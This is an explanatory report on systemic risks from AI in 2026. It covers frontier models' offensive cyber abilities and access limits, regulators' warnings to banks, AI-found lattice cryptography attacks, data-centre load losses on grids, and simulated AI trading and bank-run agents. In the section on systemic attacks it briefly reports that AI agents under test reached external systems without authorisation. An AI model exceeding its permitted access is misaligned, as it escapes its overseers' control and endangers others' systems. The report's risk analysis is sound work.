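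A month after the launch, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that some security specialists thought the wider reaction was overblown. A quiet month was weak evidence for or against that view, because few people outside the selected organisations could use the model.

### How long the head start lasts

A developer can restrict access to a model only while it keeps the weights private. Once the weights are published, anyone can download the model, remove its safeguards and run it without being monitored. Restricting a model therefore gives defenders time to prepare only until an equally capable open-weight model is released.

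In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put this lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. A long attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models used for comparison, but $46 with the best open model and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI then released Kimi K3, which the British and US governments jointly tested in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, compared with an average of 76.2 percent for the top US models.

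By December, much of that reassurance no longer held. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched Mythos 5, the June successor to Mythos Preview, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Moonshot had published its weights in November, five months after Mythos 5 was released. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. According to Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42.

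Limits on access are still useful because a five-month delay is long enough to install many patches, although a bank would need far longer to replace a forty-year-old payment system that nobody can patch safely. Uren (2026) therefore went too far in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, which argued in June that progress in open-weight models would soon make such limits pointless.

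The head start also depends on governments. In its July note, the ESRB reported that Anthropic had cited US export controls in suspending access to the affected models, and that this effectively halted Glasswing. European banks that had waited for access to the best tool for finding their own flaws lost it for reasons unrelated to their security.

### Can defenders repair faster?

Defenders have the same models as attackers and some advantages. They have their own source code, need no one's permission to search it, and can do so before a product goes on sale. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, told Anthropic's programme that advanced models had done a year's worth of its attack testing in under three weeks. Attackers can no longer use a flaw once the maker has fixed it and customers have installed the fix. The modest result at curl suggests that a well-checked program can start to run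 out of flaws that AI can find, which would favour defenders in the long run.

The ESRB expects attackers to gain more from AI than defenders at first, with the defensive benefits arriving gradually over the next few years. The main reason is that AI speeds up the parts of a repair that were already quickest. A model may find a flaw and write the correction in an hour, but a bank still has to test the patch against its other systems, get approval for the change and find a time when it can interrupt the service. Financial rules require many of these steps. Smaller firms have fewer specialists, and some open-source projects have too few volunteers to handle a large number of bug reports.

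Finding more flaws can raise the danger for a while. In the example, each flaw leaves a firm exposed for 19 days, so a firm whose software has one serious flaw a month has about 0.6 open flaws on an average day. If the number of flaws rises to 3.6 times the earlier level, as it did at the 21 organisations in May, that average rises to about 2.3. This is a worst case, because it assumes that attackers exploit every flaw and that the extra load doesn't change how fast the firm patches.

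Patching faster also creates systemic risk. If all 1,000 firms install a faulty patch on the first day, all 1,000 may stop working. If they spread installation evenly over 20 days, a fault that appears immediately affects only the first 50, but the other 950 remain open to attack. The ESRB expects more outages as firms cut back on testing, and cites the CrowdStrike failure, which by some estimates cost the largest US companies over $5 billion. That failure happened before these models existed, so it isn't evidence that AI has made bad updates more common.

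There is better evidence that the number of patches has risen. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Microsoft and other companies were visibly issuing more patches, but nobody had yet observed widespread exploitation of the newly disclosed flaws. That fits the defenders' case so far, but it could also mean that most attackers did not yet have models good enough to exploit the flaws, and the open-weight model that matched Mythos 5 arrived only in November.

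### From "elevated" to "severe"

The ESRB rated systemic cyber risk "elevated" in March 2026 and "severe" in June, as it announced on 7 July in *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). In a formal warning published the same day, it said that no fully effective framework existed for dealing with attacks on many institutions at once. It called on AI companies, software makers, open-source maintainers, banks and governments to coordinate their response, since no bank can repair a shared library alone.

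Parts of the warning go beyond the public evidence. It says AI models can carry out fully automated attacks on complex systems, but AISI had shown this only on undefended simulated networks. The note behind the warning cites AISI's 32-step test and acknowledges that there is little data on how the models perform in the real world. The case for the higher rating therefore depends mostly on how fast capability is growing and how much software financial firms share, both of which are well documented.

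On the day of the warning, the ECB's chief bank supervisor wrote to the heads of the euro area's largest banks. The letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), asked for action plans by 31 October to speed up patching "at scale", improve monitoring and check whether outside suppliers were ready. The ECB also postponed its annual questionnaire on banks' technology risks from September to the following February so that staff could concentrate on this work. The ESRB had called the models a paradigm shift, but Buch took a calmer view, writing that they greatly increased the speed and scale of existing risks without introducing entirely new ones.

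The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators from 24 countries and jurisdictions, took the warning to the G20 on 31 August. According to the FSB (2026), its chair, Andrew Bailey, named cyber risk as the most immediate concern about advanced AI in a letter to finance ministers. In *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, Bailey (2026) warned that AI could change the economics of cyber risk enough to undermine confidence across markets. He also asked firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies", Martin reported. A bank that plans only for an attack on itself may be relying on a rival, a cloud company or a repair team that is dealing with the same attack.

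Britain's National Risk Register describes a worst case in which attackers overwrite the data of financial infrastructure, and restoring the systems takes years. People who no longer trust their account balances withdraw their money, which threatens banks that the attackers never touched. The register presents this as a scenario to plan for, not a forecast.

*Decoding the cyber-AI nexus* (2026), by Wendelborn and three ECB colleagues, added cost comparisons and attack records in November. EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026) summarises the study's argument that attackers can use cheap agents while defenders pay for the most advanced models and wait for approval to use them. Chinese models had matched Mythos on simpler tests within four months of its release, but only the most advanced models could pass the harder ones. The price gap therefore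 most helps attackers who try simple methods on thousands of firms, and a flaw in shared software would also do the most damage if exploited at that scale.

### No systemic attack so far

As of early December 2026, no AI-assisted attack is publicly known to have stopped an entire system, financial or otherwise. According to the ESRB, criminals and governments already use AI to improve their attacks. AI agents under test at several organisations have also reached external systems without authorisation. The three crises in the ESRB's note, which range from thefts at small banks to a coordinated attack on payment systems, are hypothetical.

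Attack statistics are a poor guide to whether this is changing. The database used in the ECB study shows a rise since 2023, but it widened its inclusion rules in February of that year. It covers attacks that are political or affect critical infrastructure and leaves out many ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock an organisation's data and demand payment. Victims may also not know whether an attacker used AI.

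Some of these steps have more evidence than others. In simulations, models have exploited flaws and captured undefended networks, and CrowdStrike's failure showed that one fault in shared software can stop many organisations at once. It remains a conjecture that attackers could use AI to get past the active defences of many large institutions at once and keep those institutions out of action long enough to stop payments or credit.

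### Cryptography

Almost every digital system relies on the same small set of mathematical methods to keep messages secret and prove who sent them. Banks use them to authorise payments, and computers use them to check that a software update comes from its maker. If somebody broke one of the main methods, attackers could forge updates as well as read messages, so the usual way of distributing a repair would become unsafe.

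Replacing an encryption method takes years, and attackers can store encrypted data now to read later. The time that data must stay secret therefore has to be added to the time needed to patch. If a bank needs eight years to replace its encryption, its records must stay secret for five years after that, and an attack becomes practical in ten years, the last records encrypted with the old method will be exposed for the final three years they need to stay secret.

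Organisations have begun replacing their cryptographic methods because a large quantum computer could break the ones most widely used today. Buch told banks in July that the switch "must start now". Many of the new methods rely on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, in which certain points are very hard to find.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography with results that an internal Claude model had found. Three support the security of some lattice systems, and one describes a new attack, as The Record (2026) reported in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*. The attack solves certain lattice problems on a quantum computer in quasi-polynomial time, so longer keys add much less protection against it than designers would want.

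In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, a panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (2026), found that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the US standards for exchanging keys and signing messages. The panel expects the attack to improve but still advised organisations to continue the switch. The US standards agency said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards (*NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security*, 2026).

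In a separate warning that week, US officials cited unpublished discoveries and urged a faster switch away from encryption methods already in use, although they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that these discoveries were separate from Anthropic's, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026). Outsiders cannot judge how serious the discoveries are until somebody publishes the details.

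The two warnings make the choice harder because delay leaves data protected by methods that officials now trust less, while a hurried switch could move most of the world onto one family of mathematics just as AI has begun to find new attacks on it. NIST has also approved a signature method that does not rely on lattices, which gives organisations an alternative for checking software updates. They can adopt it quickly only if they know which method each of their systems uses and can replace that method without rewriting the rest of the system.

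## Electricity grids and other physical infrastructure

AI affects physical infrastructure in two largely separate ways. The data centres that run it are among the largest users of electricity, and companies that operate power grids, waterworks and phone networks use AI for forecasting and to monitor, and sometimes control, their equipment. Data centres have already disturbed the grid several times without any attack or model error.

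### How a grid stays in balance

A grid stores little electricity, so power stations have to generate almost exactly what customers use at every moment. The speed of the spinning generators sets the frequency of the current, which in North America is 60 cycles a second (60 hertz, or Hz). If a large customer suddenly disconnects, the turbines still receive the same steam or water but have less load holding them back, so they speed up and the frequency rises. Automatic controllers called governors then reduce the flow of steam or water.

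Voltage rises as well, because lines lose less voltage when they carry less current. According to POWER Magazine, voltage can keep rising when generators are already at minimum output and cannot go lower, so operators have to switch off the capacitor banks that normally support it. Engineers have traditionally planned for the opposite problem, the sudden loss of a large power station.

### Six faults in 82 seconds

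The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets standards for the high-voltage grid in the United States and much of Canada. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes how, on 10 July 2024, demand suddenly fell by about 1,500 megawatts (MW), roughly the output of one and a half large nuclear reactors.

At about 7 p.m. a lightning arrestor failed on a transmission line in Northern Virginia and caused a short circuit. Automatic switches at each end of the line tried three times to reconnect it, but the fault remained, so the area had six short circuits in 82 seconds. Protective relays cleared each one correctly within 42 to 66 milliseconds, but each time the local voltage fell to between 25 and 40 percent of normal.

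Data centres protect their computers with uninterruptible power supplies, whose batteries or flywheels take over when the voltage dips. Many return to the grid as soon as it recovers. At some of the Virginia sites, the systems also counted dips, and three within a minute typically switched the site to backup power until somebody reconnected it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of demand then left the grid for hours.

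Frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz and voltage at 7 percent above normal, neither of which endangered the grid. It was more worrying that planning studies had not predicted such losses, as NERC (2026) later acknowledged. Every device had worked as its owner intended, since the relays protected the line and the data centres protected their computers. But many data centres used the same counting rule, so they disconnected at the same time.

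### A larger loss and a second wave

Cheerla and Yogarathnam (2026), in *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*, collected measurements of this and later events in Virginia.

| Date | Demand lost | How it unfolded |
|---|---|---|
| 10 July 2024 | About 1,500 MW | Most left at the third dip and stayed off for hours |
| 17 February 2025 | About 1,800 MW | Most left after the third dip |
| 3 May 2025 | About 540 MW | Data centres returned in 15 to 20 minutes |
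| 19 June 2025 | About 1,300 MW | Much of the load returned within a minute |
| 22 July 2026 | About 3,800 MW | High voltage from the first loss caused a second |

The July 2026 loss was the largest that PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, has experienced. After a mechanical failure on one line, data centres using 2,970 MW switched to backup power. The drop in demand raised the voltage, which caused data centres using another 1,099 MW to disconnect. This was a small but real example of a cascade, whereas most cascades in the literature on AI risk are hypothetical. PJM's total demand fell by nearly 4 percent. Operators cut generation and brought the imbalance back within its limit in nine minutes, compared with the 30 that NERC allows.

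The frequency reached 60.092 Hz. Generators in the eastern grid must be able to stay connected indefinitely at up to 60.5 Hz. If frequency rose in proportion to the demand lost, it would take a loss of about 20,000 MW to reach that level. This estimate is rough because governors have less room to respond on a quiet night, but high voltage near clusters of data centres still seems to be the more immediate danger. Small grids have less margin. In Ireland, faults between 2022 and 2025 disconnected 16 to 52 percent of data-centre demand, and the frequency changed by up to 0.26 Hz per second.

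NERC and PJM did not separate AI from other computing in the Virginia losses, so these events are evidence about data centres in general. In Texas, cryptocurrency mines accounted for 28 of the 32 large events that the grid operator analysed.

### From alerts to binding standards

NERC issued an alert about large loads in September 2025, and the replies showed that utilities generally lacked procedures for handling them. On 4 May 2026, NERC issued a stronger alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). It set out seven "essential actions", such as collecting data centres' power-supply settings, installing fault recorders and giving control rooms a direct line to the sites, but utilities faced no penalty for ignoring these actions.

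Six days before the 3,800 MW loss, the US energy regulator, FERC, issued an order, *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), giving NERC until 31 December to file enforceable standards. According to NERC (2026), the drafts cover connection studies, exchange of operating data, and protection and monitoring. Walton (2026) reported in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* that they would apply to sites of 50 MW or more connected at 100 kilovolts or above. Patel (2026) reported in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC's board adopted the standards on 26 October and that NERC submitted its proposals to FERC in November.

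This first set does not require data centres to stay connected through a dip. PJM expects NERC to add that requirement in 2027.

### Why AI training makes demand swing

NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) gives strong oscillations that develop within seconds as another reason for the May alert. AI training can produce these oscillations because thousands of chips each work on part of a calculation, then pause together to exchange results. During the pause, the power draw of an Nvidia H100 chip falls by 80 percent almost instantly, according to *EasyRider* (2026). An H100 uses up to 700 watts, so if 50,000 of them paused at once, demand would drop by about 28 MW and then jump back with each pause.

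That is tiny compared with the Virginia losses, but timing matters as well as size. Groups of generators hundreds of miles apart can swing slowly against each other, and small, well-timed pushes make the swings grow. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) points out that the length of a training step sets the frequency of the pushes. A four-second step pushes the grid at 0.25 Hz. In 2019 a steam turbine in Florida produced a 200 MW oscillation at that frequency, and it reached New England at 50 MW and lasted 18 minutes.

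*Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) simulated AI loads on simplified models of the western and northeastern grids and found that the loads could amplify power swings. According to *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026), answering users' questions should cause smaller swings than training models, because fewer servers work in step. That study used representative load patterns because it lacked real-world data.

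Over about a year, the Virginia utility Dominion recorded power swings at about 0.40 Hz. Engineers first took them for instability in the grid, but they came from the computing work itself. A separate oscillation at 14.7 Hz lasted about two hours, and the data centre's owner traced it to the power supplies. A continent-wide resonance caused by AI training has appeared only in simulation. Damage to turbines may come first. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) warns that rapid swings wear out turbine shafts, which take a long time to replace.

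### Scarcity and instability

In November 2026 the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected that data centres would double their annual electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the increase. That is an average of 114,000 MW, up from about 55,000 MW in 2025. The IEA also expects slow grid connections and equipment shortages to limit growth. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the grids there can now support, and developers will not build all of them.

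People often confuse this shortage with the disturbances in Virginia, but the two problems need different remedies.

| | Slow scarcity | Fast instability |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | Demand outgrows power stations and lines | A large load vanishes or swings |
| Time to respond | Months to years | Milliseconds to minutes |
| First signs | Higher prices and long waits for a connection | Jumps in frequency and voltage |
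| Main remedies | New capacity, faster connections, lower use at peak times | Equipment that tolerates dips and smooths demand |

The losses of demand in Virginia left the grid with too much power, so more power stations would not have prevented them. On a hot afternoon when supplies are short, the same switch to backup generators could help, provided the operator had asked for it and the sites disconnected gradually. Many of the reforms that grid operators proposed in November concern power shortages. PJM wants to study new customers and new power stations in a single one-year review, and other operators proposed rules for customers that bring their own generation, according to Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*.

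Governments have years of warning before a shortage, so a shortage alone is less likely to stop a grid. But it leaves the grid with smaller reserves when something else fails.

### AI in the control room

Most AI used near physical equipment is not generative. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by nine agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, sorts AI uses by how close they are to the machinery. Some local controllers run small predictive models that spot anomalies or balance loads. In supervisory systems, models detect early signs of equipment trouble and recommend actions to operators. Large language models typically run on the business network, where they may process data exported from the plant.

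Grid operators use machine learning to forecast demand, wind and sunshine. Water companies use it to find leaks and plan pumping. Phone companies give software direct control to switch off idle radio equipment at night, though a mistake would usually do little more than slow some customers' connections.

In non-binding guidance, CISA recommends that operators limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, and that they keep a way to return to conventional automation or manual operation. It also advises them to ask whether a product works without the internet and whether they can turn its AI features off. It says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because they can invent plausible but false readings.

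Human oversight is a weak safeguard if the operator's only source of information is the AI. The guidance warns that operators may miss a danger because the AI missed it, and may lose the skill to run equipment by hand. It suggests training them to check the AI against other instruments and their own senses.

### From a wrong forecast to a power cut

Suppose an AI model that forecasts electricity demand was trained on data with no late-September heatwaves. During one, it forecasts an evening peak of 30,000 MW, and the grid operator schedules that much generation plus 2,500 MW of reserves. By mid-afternoon, meters show demand running above the forecast. A sceptical operator would start more power stations, but this one trusts the model and waits. Demand reaches 32,000 MW that evening, leaving only 500 MW of reserves. If a 1,000 MW power station then fails, the grid is 500 MW short.

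Devices that don't use the forecast then take over. Governors increase the output of any generator with spare capacity. If the frequency still falls, relays in substations cut off blocks of customers, starting at around 59.5 Hz in the eastern United States, until supply matches demand again. Other relays disconnect lines and generators before they are damaged. Some districts lose power for the evening, but the grid as a whole probably keeps running.

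This chain of events is conjectured, and two things could make it worse. A grid that is short of power can normally import it from neighbouring grids, but if they use the same forecasting model, they may be short on the same evening. The relays could also fail together if an attacker changed their settings. As the Virginia incident showed, devices that protect their owners' equipment do not necessarily protect the grid.

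### When the grid needs the data centre

Data centres need electricity from the grid and grid operators need computing, as in models of interdependent networks. For now, grid operators depend only weakly on outside data centres, because control rooms have traditionally run on their own computers with their own backup power.

Cloud services could make power grids and data centres more dependent on each other. CISA notes that some industrial devices with built-in AI may need an internet connection to work. If a grid operator moved its essential tools to a distant data centre, a long blackout could exhaust that site's fuel and leave the operator without the tools it needs to restore power. Recovery is delicate even without this dependence, because thousands of megawatts of computing reconnecting at once would disrupt the grid again. NERC therefore wants agreements with large customers to limit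 how fast they reconnect.

### Keeping data centres connected

The most direct remedy is a ride-through rule, which requires a customer to stay connected during a brief disturbance or recover quickly afterwards. Denmark has had one since 2024, and rules in Texas, Ireland and Australia took effect between August and November 2026. Texas requires a site to regain 90 percent of its earlier demand within two seconds after the voltage recovers, while Ireland and Australia allow half a second. PJM (2026) proposed a rule in September for new and existing sites.

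It is technically possible for a data centre to stay connected to the grid during a voltage dip. Cheerla and Yogarathnam describe a data centre of about 200 MW in New Mexico that kept running from the grid when the grid's voltage fell by half, although the current it drew doubled. Extra current can deepen a dip, so some rules require sites to reduce their power in proportion to the voltage.

Changing which dips data centres count may also help. Some now count only those that last longer than a tenth of a second, which would have excluded all six dips in July 2024. This change might have made little difference in July 2026, when a single fault was enough.

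There is less evidence that the rules work. Owners mostly use computer models to show that they comply, and in a review of 160 documents Cheerla and Yogarathnam found no model of a particular data centre that had correctly predicted its response to a new, measured disturbance. In one comparison, a standard model's estimate of the current was off by 112 percent during a deep dip. The next serious fault near the first sites built to the Texas rule will be a better test than any model. Those sites were about to open in November, according to Cooper (2026), in *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability*. Cooper runs ON.energy, an energy-storage company that stands to gain from such rules.

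*Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) lists the remedies in NERC's guidance for power swings during AI training, including chips that draw power more smoothly, software, and energy storage in the server racks. The EasyRider prototype puts storage in the rack's power supply, so that a sudden 80 percent drop in power reaches the grid as a gradual change over tens of seconds. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes software that smooths the swings by running extra calculations, and reports a trial on a large training cluster. Southern Company, a US utility, limits swings between 0.1 and 5 Hz to 10 MW at each site, a limit that 50,000 H100s could well exceed without smoothing.

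Data centres can also help the grid, but the trials have been small. In a 2018 pilot by Norway's grid operator, Statnett, backup batteries at a data centre responded quickly to a call for power but did not sustain the response for 30 seconds. In Phoenix in 2025, the company Emerald AI cut the power use of 256 AI chips by a quarter for three hours by slowing or postponing work. Such flexibility eases power shortages, but it could cause instability if hundreds of sites responded to the same price signal in the same second, so operators would need to stagger the cuts.

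## Financial markets run by similar AI agents

When many investors follow the same rule to sell as share prices fall, their selling can push prices down further, much as Virginia's data centres disturbed the grid by switching to backup power together. Markets had this problem long before generative AI, but AI agents could make it worse by giving millions of small investors automatic selling rules that mainly large institutions used to have.

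### When selling causes more selling

In the 1980s many US pension funds adopted portfolio insurance, a trading method that limits losses by selling shares as prices fall. In one simple version, a fund with $100 million sets a floor of $80 million. The $20 million above the floor is its cushion, and it holds three times the cushion, or $60 million, in shares. If share prices fall by 10 percent, the fund loses $6 million and its shares are worth $54 million. The cushion shrinks to $14 million, so the fund may hold only $42 million in shares and must sell $12 million worth.

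One fund can do this without moving the market. When many funds do it, their sales push prices down further, and the lower prices require another round of sales. If each round lowers prices by a fraction k of the fall that caused it, then:

total fall = first fall × (1 + k + k² + …) = first fall / (1 − k)

A first fall of 4 percent becomes 8 percent if k = 0.5 and 20 percent if k = 0.8. If k reaches 1, the selling continues until the funds have nothing left to sell or other investors step in. k rises as more money follows the rule, so a method that was harmless for its first users can become dangerous once it is popular.

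By October 1987 investors had $60–90 billion of shares under portfolio insurance, according to figures that Kohli collected. On 19 October the Dow Jones index fell by 22.6 percent, its largest one-day percentage loss. Portfolio insurers sold futures contracts equivalent to about $4 billion of shares that day. Economists still disagree about how much of the crash portfolio insurers caused, because stock markets in countries with little portfolio insurance also fell heavily.

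On 6 May 2010, the day of the flash crash, an investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion. It was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, passed many of the contracts back and forth among themselves. That raised the volume, so the program sold faster. The Dow fell to about 9 percent below its opening level. The futures exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds, and within about 20 minutes prices had recovered most of the drop.

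In the 1987 crash, many investors followed similar rules, while in the 2010 crash, one seller's program reacted to trading that other programs had created. Neither crash brought down the banking system.

### How AI could turn losses into a crisis

A fall in share prices threatens the financial system when it damages the firms that lend, hold deposits or process payments. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), a report for the ESRB's Advisory Scientific Committee, examines how AI might contribute to such damage. It considers how 11 existing features of AI could affect each of five known sources of systemic risk in finance. The table gives examples involving three of those features: speed, the uniformity of models and users' overreliance on AI.

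| Source of risk | What it means | How AI could make it worse |
|---|---|---|
| Liquidity mismatch | A bank owes depositors money on demand but has lent it out for years | Users find a flaw in a model they all trusted and rush to sell what it recommended |
| Common exposure | Many firms lose money from the same event | Similar models recommend similar investments, and users follow them without checking |
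| Interconnectedness | Trouble at one firm reaches others through loans and services | Many firms use the same AI for a wide range of tasks |
| Lack of substitutes | Nobody can quickly replace a failed supplier | Users who rely on one tool neglect other sources of information |
| Leverage | Investors who have borrowed have to sell as their losses grow | Faster and more similar reactions squeeze those sales into a shorter time |

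Cecchetti and colleagues link the difficulty of monitoring AI to all five sources, and they link model uniformity and the small number of AI suppliers to four sources each. They did not estimate the strength of these links, and they point out that a feature linked to two sources could be more dangerous than one linked to four.

They explain how overreliance during a calm period could lead to a crisis. Research on trust suggests that people are slow to trust an algorithm, then trust it almost blindly, but after a mistake abandon it faster than they would a human adviser. Investors might therefore take more risk while a shared model does well, then all withdraw when it first fails. Models trained on the same historical data may also underestimate the same rare event. Investors could then run as soon as they learn that the event is more likely than they thought, even if it never happens.

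Flash crashes have done little lasting harm so far because prices recovered quickly and few institutions were involved. Cecchetti and colleagues worry that AI could bring the speed of flash crashes to slower parts of the financial system.

### A simulation of AI investment advice

Kohli's October 2026 study simulates AI agents that manage the savings of ordinary investors. The underlying share prices come from the real daily returns of 20 large US companies between 1990 and 2022, reshuffled in blocks of about 20 days. Every trading day, the simulation goes through five steps:

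1. Each client's agent forms a view of the 20 shares. Part of the view is common to all AI providers, part is specific to the agent's own provider, and part reflects the client's circumstances. The agent also expects recent trends to continue.
2. If the client talks to the agent that day, the agent updates its plan for which shares to hold. The chance of a conversation is 10 percent after a day without any price change and 70 percent after a change four times the usual size.
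3. The agent runs an automatic risk check, whether or not the client has talked to it. Half the agents cut their clients' shareholdings when prices become more volatile than a set target. Three in ten halve a client's shareholdings once the client's portfolio is more than 15 percent below its peak.
4. The agent places all the necessary orders at once.
5. The orders move prices. The effect grows with the square root of the orders that the market has not yet absorbed, so four times as much selling pushes prices down twice as far. It is also larger when prices are already volatile.

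If prices fall in the last step, volatility and clients' losses increase, so more agents may sell at the next day's risk check.

Kohli calculates that the agents' views are equivalent to those of about two independent investors, however many clients they serve. The client's own circumstances account for 40 percent of the variation in views. Of the rest, 48 percent is common to all providers, an estimate taken from the trading experiments of Ross and colleagues. With the concentration index of 0.66 for chatbots, the correlation between two clients' views is:

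0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66) ≈ 0.49

One divided by 0.49 is about 2. Splitting the market among a very large number of equal providers would raise the figure only to 3.5.

Kohli measures the danger by how far the agents' own trades push the market down in the worst 1 percent of five-day periods. This tail liquidation is 1.41 percent if agents manage 5 percent of the market and 2.16 percent if they manage 15 percent. It is 1.47 to 1.90 times as large as with older robo-advisers that use the same market views but review each client once every 21 trading days, on staggered dates. These ratios are imprecise. At a 5 percent market share, the estimate is 1.82, with a margin of error of 0.79.

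Kohli also replayed past crashes with agents added to the market. In 2020 the 20 shares fell by 39.7 percent, and agents with a tenth of the market would have deepened that fall by 8.58 percentage points. In the slower crash of 2008, the agents would have made the fall about 1.5 percentage points smaller, because they sold early and started buying again before prices reached the bottom.

In a ten-year simulation, annual volatility was 19.5 percent without AI agents and 19.7 percent when they managed 15 percent of the market, so a supervisor who watched only ordinary volatility would have little warning of systemic risk.

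### Why changing providers made no difference

More competition between AI companies may not stop millions of clients from acting like two investors. In Kohli's simulation, replacing the dominant provider with ten equal ones changed tail liquidation by only 0.2 percent, well within the margin of error.

The agents' views of companies mostly lead them to sell one company's shares and buy another's, which has little effect on the market as a whole. A market-wide fall requires agents to sell shares of every kind at once, and the risk check makes them do this regardless of how their model rates each company. The agents all measure volatility from the same prices and by the same method, so switching model providers doesn't change when the risk check is triggered.

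Changing the automatic rules worked much better:

| Change | Effect on tail liquidation |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | About 0% |
| A large amount of random noise in each agent's views | +12% |
| Each trade spread over five days | −24% |
| A limit on agents' trading when they trade unusually heavily | −35% |
| Different risk-check settings for different clients | −52% |
| The last three changes together | −63% |

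The combination had no measurable cost for clients. It also worked in all 14 variations of the model that Kohli tried, with reductions of 59 to 70 percent. The best single measure depended on the selling rule. Varying the settings worked well against rules triggered by volatility, while slower trading worked better against rules triggered by losses.

Using several providers did help with a different danger, false news fed to a single provider. The market fell by 1.05 percent when Kohli fed false bad news to the provider that served 80 percent of clients, but by only 0.19 percent when the same news reached one of ten equal providers. If every provider received it, the market fell by about 1.2 to 1.3 percent in both cases.

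These numbers depend on assumptions that nobody can yet check. Kohli's agents follow formulas and are not language models. Because there are no data on how real investment agents trade at scale, Kohli had to choose how much of the market the agents manage and how many follow each selling rule. The simulation also leaves out bonds, currencies and professional traders, who might buy cheap shares from the agents or sell ahead of them and make the fall worse.

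The result for providers also depends on the assumption that agents mostly disagree about which shares to hold. If real language models all favoured selling shares in general, the outcome would be closer to the test with false news, where the number of clients on the affected model had a large effect. The finding about selling rules is more reliable because it does not depend on how language models make decisions. Portfolio insurers in 1987 sold on the same day without sharing an AI model.

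### Bank runs among AI agents

Even a sound bank cannot repay all its depositors at once. In March 2023, depositors at Silicon Valley Bank asked to withdraw more than $40 billion in one day, and the bank failed. An AI agent with access to its owner's account could withdraw money in the middle of the night in response to bad news about the bank.

*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) tests how AI agents behave in such situations, using a simulation called FRAIL with three settings. In the first, 15 agents have deposits in one bank and decide in each of 12 rounds whether to withdraw. The bank pays them from its cash first, then by selling assets at a discount. In the second, eight lenders decide whether to extend their loans to a borrower whose assets pay out later. In the third, 15 investors decide whether to pledge money to a project that needs 14 pledges.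 If fewer pledge, they get their money back.

Seven language models went through each setting five times. No agent had instructions to cause trouble, and the bank and the borrower would have survived if everyone had left their money in. Even so, the bank failed in 77 percent of its trials and the borrower in 83 percent, compared with 23 percent for the crowdfunding projects. Crowdfunding was safer because an investor who hesitates does not use up money the others need.

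Fu and colleagues then let the agents make binding commitments. The table shows how many of the 35 attempts in each setting failed.

| Arrangement | Bank run | Debt | Crowdfunding |
|---|---|---|---|
| No commitments | 27 | 29 | 8 |
| The bank, borrower or founder pays agents to commit | 16 | 17 | 1 |
| The bank, borrower or founder asks for unpaid commitments | 10 | 13 | 5 |
| Participants form their own coalition | 9 | 15 | 5 |

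Paying depositors to stay worked less well than asking them or letting them organise themselves. The promised payments added to the bank's debts, so it made few offers. Early commitments seemed to matter most. When agents committed more than 45 percent of the money within the first three rounds, 82 percent of attempts succeeded, compared with 37 percent when they committed 10 percent or less. In some cases, agents who had not committed could see the total committed, and at least one gave it as a reason to stay.

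The experiment shows that capable models can cause a run, but the failure rates are not a forecast, because Fu and colleagues deliberately chose conditions in which both success and failure were possible. The simulation also has no central bank and no deposit insurance, which in practice gives most households little reason to run. It has no human players either, so it cannot show whether AI agents are more likely to run than people.

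Random draws may also have caused some of the runs. Each agent gave a probability of withdrawing, and the simulation used it to draw the agent's action at random. If all 15 depositors answer "20 percent", an average of three withdraw per round, although each would probably have stayed if asked for a yes-or-no decision.

Results also varied between models. DeepSeek's agents saved the bank in all five attempts but let the borrower fail in all five. Every agent in an attempt used the same model, so FRAIL cannot show whether a mixture of models would be more stable.

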